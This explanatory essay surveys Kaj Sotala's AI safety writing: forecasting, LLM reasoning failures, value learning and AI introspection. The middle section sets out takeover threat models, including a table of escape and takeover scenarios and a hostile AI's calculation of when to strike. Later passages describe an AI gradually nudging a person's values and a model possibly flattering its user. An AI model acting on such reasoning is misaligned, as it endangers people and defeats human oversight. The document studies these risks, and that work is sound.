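His example of pattern recognition comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire felt wrong, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but the fire had been too hot, too quiet and too little affected by water to match the kitchen fires he knew. When no familiar pattern fits, an expert has to simulate how the situation arose and what might happen next. Klein found that people's simulations usually stop at about three causes and six steps.

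To gauge the value of better simulation, Sotala looked at a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The tournament scored each forecast's error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible), with constant 50–50 guesses scoring 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later, the superforecasters scored 0.07. Always giving the true outcome a 57% chance would score 0.37, and always giving it an 81% chance would score 0.07. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days.

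Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the topics, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. He infers that a modest increase in the number of factors a mind can consider at once might greatly improve its predictions. An AI could investigate many possible causes in parallel and combine the results in one explicit model, which it could correct after each mistake.

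Some events would remain unpredictable. The accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, and superforecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the September 11, 2001 attacks, though they could predict how governments would react afterwards. Sotala adds that predictability depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and an AI might find usable patterns where people see none.

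On speed, he argues that human learning is limited by factors unrelated to the benefits of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes. Within the human range, greater ability continues to bring benefits. Among people who had tested in the top 1% when young, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected for one-in-10,000 ability, 19% earned patents.

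Bill Hibbard had objected that knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. Sotala replied that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and an AI could do the same with online conversations. Language models later learned in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text.

Evidence from humans can't show how far the scale extends beyond the best people, and Sotala said the size of an AI's advantage was unclear. He thought mathematics was a promising area because much of it is recognizing which known method might fit a problem. Theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth taking, and he suggested that learned intuition might help them choose.

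### The reasoning failures of 2025

By April 2025 Sotala doubted that the current kind of AI would lead to AGI without new ideas. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he collected simple tasks that language models failed. When asked for the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle, Claude 3.7 made pieces vanish and reappear, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when 15 were enough. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. Models that were told to ask a client one question at a time asked several at once. When writing stories, Claude had a character touch an item in her jacket pocket even though she had left the jacket in a closet.

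Sotala's explanation was that the models apply a familiar pattern without checking whether it fits. In the terms of his 2017 paper, they had an enormous stock of patterns but were poor at noticing when a situation was new. He was 70% confident that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would not change this. During the discussion he thought of ways to train models to question their first answers, and lowered his confidence to at most 30%.

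Newer models soon solved some of the tasks. Within days, readers reported that o3 and o4-mini-high had found the 15-move solution, o3 by writing a search program. GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe when it answered immediately, but blocked the trick when allowed to reason. Problems with following instructions lasted longer. One commenter found that Claude Opus 4 repeatedly marked messages of fewer than ten sentences as breaking a ten-sentence maximum. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reported that the first models had basically reached human level on SimpleBench, a broader test of everyday reasoning, where scores had been half as high a year and a half earlier.

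Sotala had said that success on his own examples would not change his mind, because companies could train models to pass them. That is reasonable for public tests, but it makes his broader prediction the better one to check. He expected models to keep improving where a program can verify the answers, but to produce few novel results and generalize poorly elsewhere.

The part about novel results has not held up. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). The part about verification has held up better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes very high performance on some large software projects to the AI's ability to build a set of tests and improve its work against them for a long time. Models did less well on Epoch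 AI's office tasks, which people had to grade by hand.

In *Kaj’s shortform feed*, his collection of short posts, Sotala warned that an AI resembling a language model could become dangerously powerful in some areas even while remaining far less capable than people in others. He added that asking when AGI will arrive could distract from this danger.

### Many routes to catastrophe

This idea was already central to "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk", his 2018 chapter in a book that Yampolskiy edited. In the usual story, a project builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics replied that such a specific story was unlikely. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala agrees that the story's many details make it less likely, but answers that it is only one of many ways things could go wrong.

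Bostrom said an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other assets are enough for it to dominate the world completely. Sotala added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. An AI could reach it with a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How skilled the AI would need to be depends on the defenses against it. For example, an AI that is mediocre at designing viruses is more dangerous in a world with poor vaccines.

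A narrow skill could let an AI cause a catastrophe, but may not be enough for it to rule or gain anything from the catastrophe. In the discussion of the 2025 post, someone who appears to be Sotala points out that an AI that killed everyone with a virus would have nobody left to maintain its power supply.

Sotala argues that rivals could lead a hostile AI to act before it was sure to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 40% chance if it prepares for another year. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will move first during that year, waiting reduces its chance of success to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, so it should act now. It would probably fail, but a failed attempt could kill millions of people and leave institutions less able to deal with the next AI.

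The power itself could come from the self-improvement, faster hardware or hardware overhang that Sotala had described in 2012. It could also belong to a population of AIs that become dominant together, or shift gradually as people hand over more and more decisions. Four of his scenarios show how these possibilities combine:

| Scenario | Strategic advantage | When the AI turns on people | Source of power | How it becomes autonomous | Number of AIs |
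|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Decisive | Once very capable | Intelligence explosion | Escapes | One |
| Gradual takeover | Major | Once very capable | Gradual shift | Owners release it for profit | Many |
| Wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Early, at poor odds | Crucial capabilities | Escapes | Many |
| "Is humanity feeling lucky?" | Decisive | Once very capable | Crucial capabilities | Stays an adviser, but nobody dares to overrule it | One |

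Earlier work had concentrated on how to stop an AI from escaping, but Sotala points out that its owners might let it out themselves. They could do so to keep up with competitors, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, out of desperation, or because they believed it was safe.

Developers increasingly release AI as agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, as Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted in their survey. This is far from running a corporation, but it weakens one reason to doubt Sotala's scenarios, namely that nobody would knowingly give an AI the means to act in the world.

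The arithmetic of a disjunctive argument is simple. Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with an invented probability of 5%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Each route to catastrophe is unlikely, but the total probability is almost three times that of any single route. This total assumes independence, but the routes in Sotala's table are not independent. The total would be only 5% if they always happened together, and 15% if no two could happen together.

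A shared cause gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers fail to make AI safe, that each route then has a 25% chance of happening, and that none can happen otherwise. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75³), or about 12%. Solving the shared problem would close all three routes, while blocking only one would leave most of the risk.

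The opposing, conjunctive approach starts from conditions that every route to catastrophe requires. In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps: people can build powerful AI that plans and acts; they have strong incentives to do so; safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways; this power-seeking grows until humanity loses control; and that loss of control is an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplied them. Six steps with a made-up probability of 60% each, for example, would give 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

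Carlsmith's estimate was also about 5%, and he later revised it upward, according to a reader's comment on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*. His method of multiplying the probabilities of each step makes it harder to overlook something that has to go wrong before a catastrophe can happen. A writer who lists routes to catastrophe can keep adding more, and each vivid story may seem more probable than it is. But multiplication can understate the risk, because someone who cautiously gives every step a middling probability will get a small answer from any long enough chain.

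The two approaches are compatible. Carlsmith's step about AIs seeking power covers many of Sotala's routes, and Sotala's routes mostly assume Carlsmith's first three steps. Sotala's catastrophe requires only a major strategic advantage, not the permanent loss of human control that Carlsmith's requires, so its probability should be higher for that reason alone. Sotala's chapter is more useful as a checklist for people designing safeguards than for calculating the total risk.

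### Suffering risks

Sotala also considered outcomes worse than extinction. In 2017, he and Lukas Gloor, a colleague at the institute, published *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. They argue that such risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that people with very different values have a common interest in preventing them.

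A superintelligence could cause suffering without aiming to. It might find programs that can suffer useful for some task and run vast numbers of them, just as a company might use animals. It might predict people by running conscious simulations of them, and mistreat or delete the simulations. Or its designers might get human values almost right, so that it fills space with new minds but an error leaves many of them miserable.

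Superintelligence could also prevent suffering. If people or their descendants spread through space without central control, competition might favor whoever expands fastest, regardless of how the minds they create feel. A superintelligence with good values could stop this. Avoiding superintelligence would therefore not remove the risk.

The main objection is that astronomical suffering may be less likely than extinction. An AI could drive humanity extinct through indifference alone, while astronomical suffering requires enormous numbers of minds that can suffer and an AI with some reason to keep them running. Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Sotala and Gloor's examples show that an AI could cause such suffering without malice, but they don't show that this is about as likely as extinction. The claim about severity is easier to defend, though it depends on how one weighs suffering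 against the loss of everything good in the future.

Even someone who accepts the risk might not put AI first. *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Vinding, 2018) argues that AI is worth studying because nobody can confidently rule out AI scenarios with large amounts of suffering, but that this doesn't justify ranking it above everything else, as some argue, because nobody can rule out many other sources of future suffering either.

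The 2017 paper's most practical idea is that some safeguards could target suffering specifically. Developers who can't guarantee that an AI will have the right values might still be able to choose how it fails. An AI that cared nothing for minds might wipe out humanity and create few new minds, while one with nearly human values might create trillions and get something important about their lives wrong. If so, giving an AI values closer to human ones does not always make it safer.

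## Defining human values so that an AI could learn them

A small error in an AI's values could be disastrous, so it matters exactly what human values are. Sotala worked on this question in 2015 and 2016, shortly before he wrote about suffering risks. He and Yampolskiy had already favored value learning in their survey, but building a machine that learns human values requires some idea of what it should look for.

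### Learning concepts before values

An instruction to protect people's rights is useless to a machine that doesn't know what a right is, and nobody can write a definition with exact conditions that cover every case. Sotala proposed a way around this in "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI", a paper for the 2015 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He reviewed evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, and suggested that an AI using similar ones might arrive at similar concepts.

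When Sotala announced the paper in the LessWrong post *My new paper: Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, a reader asked how anyone could specify a concept that nobody can define. One reply was that you can teach someone about the moon by pointing at it. Sotala said he meant something similar, a system that learns concepts without an exhaustive definition.

Sotala lists four difficulties. Human thought is embodied, and a machine without a body may never form the concept of pain as people do. Some features of human thinking may be leftovers from evolution. Concepts are social, since people work out what counts as rude or fair by dealing with each other. And someone has to compare the AI's concepts with human ones to see whether the method worked. In his first abstract, Sotala called these "possible complications". A reader objected that the paper treated most of them as core problems,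 and in the final version he called them "major challenges".

*Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015), the first of four posts on the subject, discussed how to make the comparison. Programs that learn from large amounts of text represent each word as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", although nobody taught the program about gender. Sotala himself raised the obvious criticism that these programs picked up human categories because they learned from human sentences.

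He therefore suggested borrowing a test from neuroscience. In a 2011 experiment, Shinkareva and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read words for tools and dwellings and while they looked at drawings of them. A program learned to distinguish the two categories using the reading scans of all but one participant, then tried to classify the remaining person's scans for drawings. It succeeded reliably for 8 of the 12 participants. Researchers might similarly match a person's brain activity for "cat" with an AI's internal activity. This is still far from checking a moral concept, because tools and dwellings are easy to tell apart and the method wasn't reliable for a third of the participants.

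The leading models of 2026 learn from huge amounts of human text, so the criticism Sotala anticipated has become a reason for some optimism. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) cites research on models' internal workings that suggests models represent their own behavior in human-like terms. The full post gives an example of why this might happen. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the same job as his ex-colleague, a model has to keep track of what both characters believe and want. Sucholutsky, Kello, Griffiths and their co-authors (2024) argue, much as Sotala did, that people need to align an AI's concepts with their own before they can align its values.

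However, similar concepts in familiar situations may not be enough. Under Sotala's post, the commenter orthonormal worried about situations that human brains can't fully understand, such as new ways of manipulating people. An AI that searches for the best action may well end up in such a situation, because human examples give the least guidance there about what "good" means. Sotala replied, with low confidence, that a well-engineered AI would extend old values to new situations much as people do, though it might need a very human-like design and perhaps even a human-like body. He added that if people's present values leave a question open, a wide range of answers must be equally good. But people may also care about who chooses the answer.

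The same worry now applies to language models. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues that a model that behaves like a decent person today may not develop as a person would if further training makes it superintelligent, because it learns differently from people.

Another commenter, Houshalter, made a point also found in the survey, that an AI could understand what people mean by "good" and not care. Sotala agreed that shared concepts were only part of a solution, and said designers would also have to build the AI's goals from those concepts before giving it any freedom.

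Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that anyone knew how to extract a person's goals and work out which outcomes were good, even if they knew what the person would do in every possible situation and had unlimited time to think about it. He thought that the simplest accurate model of a person would describe many particular mental processes, with no separate part that held the person's values.

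Sotala's next paper proposes what to look for. It came out of a project that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended for a $20,000 grant. According to Kumar, the project was to combine a literature review with experiments on whether deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, could learn the concepts people use to define moral values. The paper contains only theory.

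### Why a record of choices is not enough

Economists usually infer a person's utility function from their choices. They can ignore the reasons behind those choices, which makes their models much simpler. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that a value learner has to take those reasons into account.

An addict may wish he didn't want his drug, but his purchases show only the craving. In a simpler case, the "Less Is More" task, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and then gets the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who looks only at choices would have to conclude that these children prefer two treats to five.

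The children surely made a mistake, and a defender of utility functions could say so. But Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that no one can distinguish mistakes from preferences by looking at choices alone.

Reasons also matter when the world changes. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the airplane, this rule would have let any landowner sue over a passing flight. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks the decision made sense because landowners lost little that they cared about and everyone gained a new way to travel. An AI that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have found this compromise. The court still protected the part of ownership that mattered to the farmer in the case, who won compensation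 because military planes flew so low that he had to give up raising chickens.

### How rewards turn into values

Sotala's alternative starts from reinforcement learning. Evolution favors animals that leave descendants, but an animal can't observe how an action will affect its number of descendants. It needs a more immediate signal, such as a pleasant taste or pain. Singh and colleagues defined the best possible signal, the optimal reward function, as

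r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. An agent with reward function r lives in an environment drawn at random from some distribution, h is the history of its life there, and F(h) is its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across these environments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that animals that like sweet things have five surviving offspring in the 90% of environments where sweet things are nourishing, and one in the 10% where they are poisonous. Their average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6. If animals that don't care about sweetness have three everywhere, evolution should favor the liking for sweet things, and animals will keep it even in places where it kills them. MIRI's *New paper* explains that people, in the same way, still prefer things that no longer help them to reproduce.

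An optimal reward function can also reward behavior that is useless at the time. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function made them enjoy practicing simple skills they would need later. Sotala offers this as an explanation of why children play.

Reward is different from value. The value function gives the reward that an agent can expect in future from a given state. Suppose that an action in state s1 brings a reward of 10 and nothing afterwards, and that the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. States s2, s3, s4 and s5 bring no reward themselves, but each is one action away from s1. The value of each is

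0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

A state two actions away is worth 8.1. An agent that groups s2 to s5 under one concept can apply what it learns about one of them to the rest, so it doesn't have to learn separately that each is worth reaching. Sotala therefore expects successful animals to develop concepts that group situations by their prospects of reward.

His evidence is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it formed similar representations of some screens that looked different but had similar values. This is weaker support than it seems, because DeepMind had trained the program to estimate future reward. Value also can't be the only basis for concepts. A path to food and a path to a mate might be equally valuable, but an animal still needs to tell them apart.

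Sotala defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a thing or an idea. For example, someone who has often enjoyed the company of friends comes to feel warmly about friendship itself. Friendship is an intrinsic value for that person, rather than only a means to the rewards, if that warmth would survive after the original rewards stopped.

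Affect behaves somewhat like a value function. It spreads from a bad experience to whatever leads up to it, so a person who fears snakes may begin to avoid zoos, and then any situation where someone might suggest visiting one. It also changes with the body's needs. Rats normally dislike intense salt but enjoy it when they are short of salt. However, the deprived rats started to want the salt before tasting it and finding that they now liked it. This is consistent with the brain recalculating values as circumstances change, but it suggests that feelings of pleasure reflect only part of the calculation.

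Sotala extends the theory to morality using the work of psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions. Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Most immediately condemned it, but gave reasons the story ruled out, such as birth defects. On Sotala's account, they condemn it because the concept of incest carries strong negative affect, and they come up with reasons afterwards.

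### A value learner that checks for approval

Sotala suggests that an AI could use this theory by first learning what a particular person finds rewarding, from food to moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. To judge an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. If the person's values conflicted, it would predict which side would come to feel right to the person as they considered each in turn.

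To prevent an AI from rewiring people for constant pleasure, Sotala proposes that the AI judge its actions by the person's existing values, an idea partly inspired by Christiano. If the person would not approve of the rewiring based on those values, the AI is not allowed to do it.

The safeguard works less well with another of his suggestions. The order in which people think about dilemmas may affect their conclusions, so a person's values may have no single correct end point. The AI might then nudge the person toward whichever values are easiest to satisfy, if the person's existing values allow it. People who prefer to settle such questions alone could refuse.

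A woman might want both a quiet life and a career as a concert violinist, where the quiet life is far easier to arrange. She is happy to consider new points of view, so every week the AI shows her something about how exhausting a musician's life is. Each time, her ambition loses a twentieth of its original strength, and after twenty weeks it is gone. She would have refused this outcome at the start, but the AI never broke the rule, because she approved each small step by the values she held at the time.

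The AI could instead judge the whole process by her original values. But that might tie her to values she has good reason to outgrow, a kind of "value lock-in" that Sotala wants to avoid. Another rule would let her values change but forbid the AI to choose what she sees in order to make her easier to satisfy. This would protect her better than either of the other approaches, but it would rule out the nudging that Sotala proposes.

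Consent is even harder to respect when a whole society changes. Sotala imagines AI systems co-ordinating to direct the world's population toward values that as many people as possible could agree on, and says one might be very optimistic about this. He also observes that people shape the values of those around them. Someone who refused all nudging would therefore still be influenced by the people who had accepted it.

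### Inner conflict and the divided mind

After a reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked an evaluation of its theory, Sotala added one. He used criteria much like those in his blog post *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), such as psychological realism and the ability to handle changing values. He concluded that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new, testable predictions. It also would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas.

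The only comparable proposal that Sotala knew of came from Eren Sezener, who suggested searching all possible programs for the reward function that best explains a person's actions. This method could in principle represent almost any values, but no computer could carry out the full search, and a single reward function seems unable to represent inner conflict.

Sotala's own theory has trouble with inner conflict too. The brain uses different processes for "wanting" and "liking", and he mostly set wanting aside because things that people want without liking, such as compulsions, seem less important to them. He called this a preliminary conjecture. On this view, a value learner could discount an addict's craving, and the theory can describe the wish to quit as bad feelings about being a drug user. But it doesn't fully explain why the addict still takes the drug. Sotala thought the answer might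 involve separate parts of the mind that pursue short-term and long-term rewards.

He developed this idea in "Multiagent Models of Mind", a series of LessWrong posts that he began in 2019 with support from the Foundational Research Institute. In *Sequence introduction*, he writes that treating a person as a single agent with beliefs and goals is a useful simplification that sometimes fails. He instead describes the mind as interacting subagents, which may have different beliefs and goals. Sotala notes that a subagent may be just a set of beliefs that the same system uses only some of the time, rather than a little person.

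On this view, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is a disagreement among subagents. People switch to a better course of action when the mind as a whole is confident enough that it is better, no powerful subagent blocks the change, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. An addict can be convinced that he should quit and still not quit, because one subagent expects something terrible to happen without the drug.

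Subagents may also leave a value learner with no consistent preferences to find. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala points out that many ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ordering. Suppose three subagents vote on how to spend an evening:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work | Rest | Friends |
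| B | Rest | Friends | Work |
| C | Friends | Work | Rest |

If a person's mind decided by majority vote, it could prefer work to rest, rest to friends, and friends to work, each by two votes to one. An AI that asks about work and rest first, and then compares the winner with friends, will conclude that the person most wants to see friends. If it starts with rest and friends, it will conclude that the person most wants to work. Real minds may not decide by majority vote, but the example shows how an AI's choice of questions could determine the values it finds.

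In a 2015 post, Sotala planned to understand one person's values first and combine different people's values later. But if a person consists of disagreeing subagents, even one person's values have to be combined. Someone has to decide whether a wish that usually loses to others still counts, and whether the AI should serve the person as they are or as they would be after resolving the conflict. Coherent extrapolated volition raises the same questions for humanity as a whole. In a comment on the 2015 post, Romeo Stevens suggested that the model should cover conflicts within and between people, but Sotala thought this belonged mainly to whatever method would later combine values.

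The evidence for subagents is mixed. Sotala draws on neuroscience, but also on meditation and on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts. He had long avoided the therapy's theory because it sounded fake to him, though he and several people he knew found the therapy very effective. He tried to make the theory more credible by showing how mechanisms from machine learning could produce something similar. A therapy can help people even if its theory of the mind is wrong. One reader who looked inward for subagents reported finding some that began to argue about whether they were real or make-believe.

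### When language models report feelings

Introspective reports are even harder to interpret when they come from an AI. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* (2025), Sotala says he used to dismiss everything language models wrote about their feelings, because they had learned from human text full of people describing feelings and because they gave false accounts of their own workings. For example, when researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, but its internal activity showed a very different one.

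Another Anthropic experiment made Sotala less sure. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, and edited the record so that it seemed to have answered "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the answer an accident. But when they also planted the internal activity for "bread" at an earlier point in the model's processing of the conversation, it sometimes claimed to have chosen the word on purpose. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, although its explanation of how bread related to the painting was nonsense.

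Sotala notes that people, too, can accurately report what they wanted but invent the reason. He compares Haidt's findings to how Claude sometimes declines to write an erotic scene, concedes that nothing is morally wrong with it, and still says it feels uncomfortable. He leans toward thinking that language models have "functional feelings", internal states that match their reports and play a role somewhat like the human feelings of the same names.

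Training could produce such states. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which requires an internal state that triggers the refusal. Sotala also noticed that two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes changed the style of their conversation when it became repetitive. Training on long coding tasks may have taught the model to try something new when it stopped making progress. This explanation resembles his 2016 account of how rewards shape human values, except that he does not claim the models feel anything.

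The "bread" experiment is the best of this evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its report changed too. But it concerned a single word and worked only some of the time. Sotala's examples of discomfort and boredom come from conversations, and he admits that imitation of human language could explain many of them. Denials are no more reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 told him it had no inner experience, then said its training penalized claiming otherwise, though he suspects it may have been trying to agree with him.

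Even an accurate report in human terms may come from a very unhuman mind. In a comment on another writer's post, Sotala recalled that Claude had guessed he was Finnish from fiction they had written together, though he could see no clues in it. He felt he had glimpsed a "vast alien ground layer" beneath the character he usually talked to. He is uncertain enough about whether language models are conscious that he tries to treat them with some respect.
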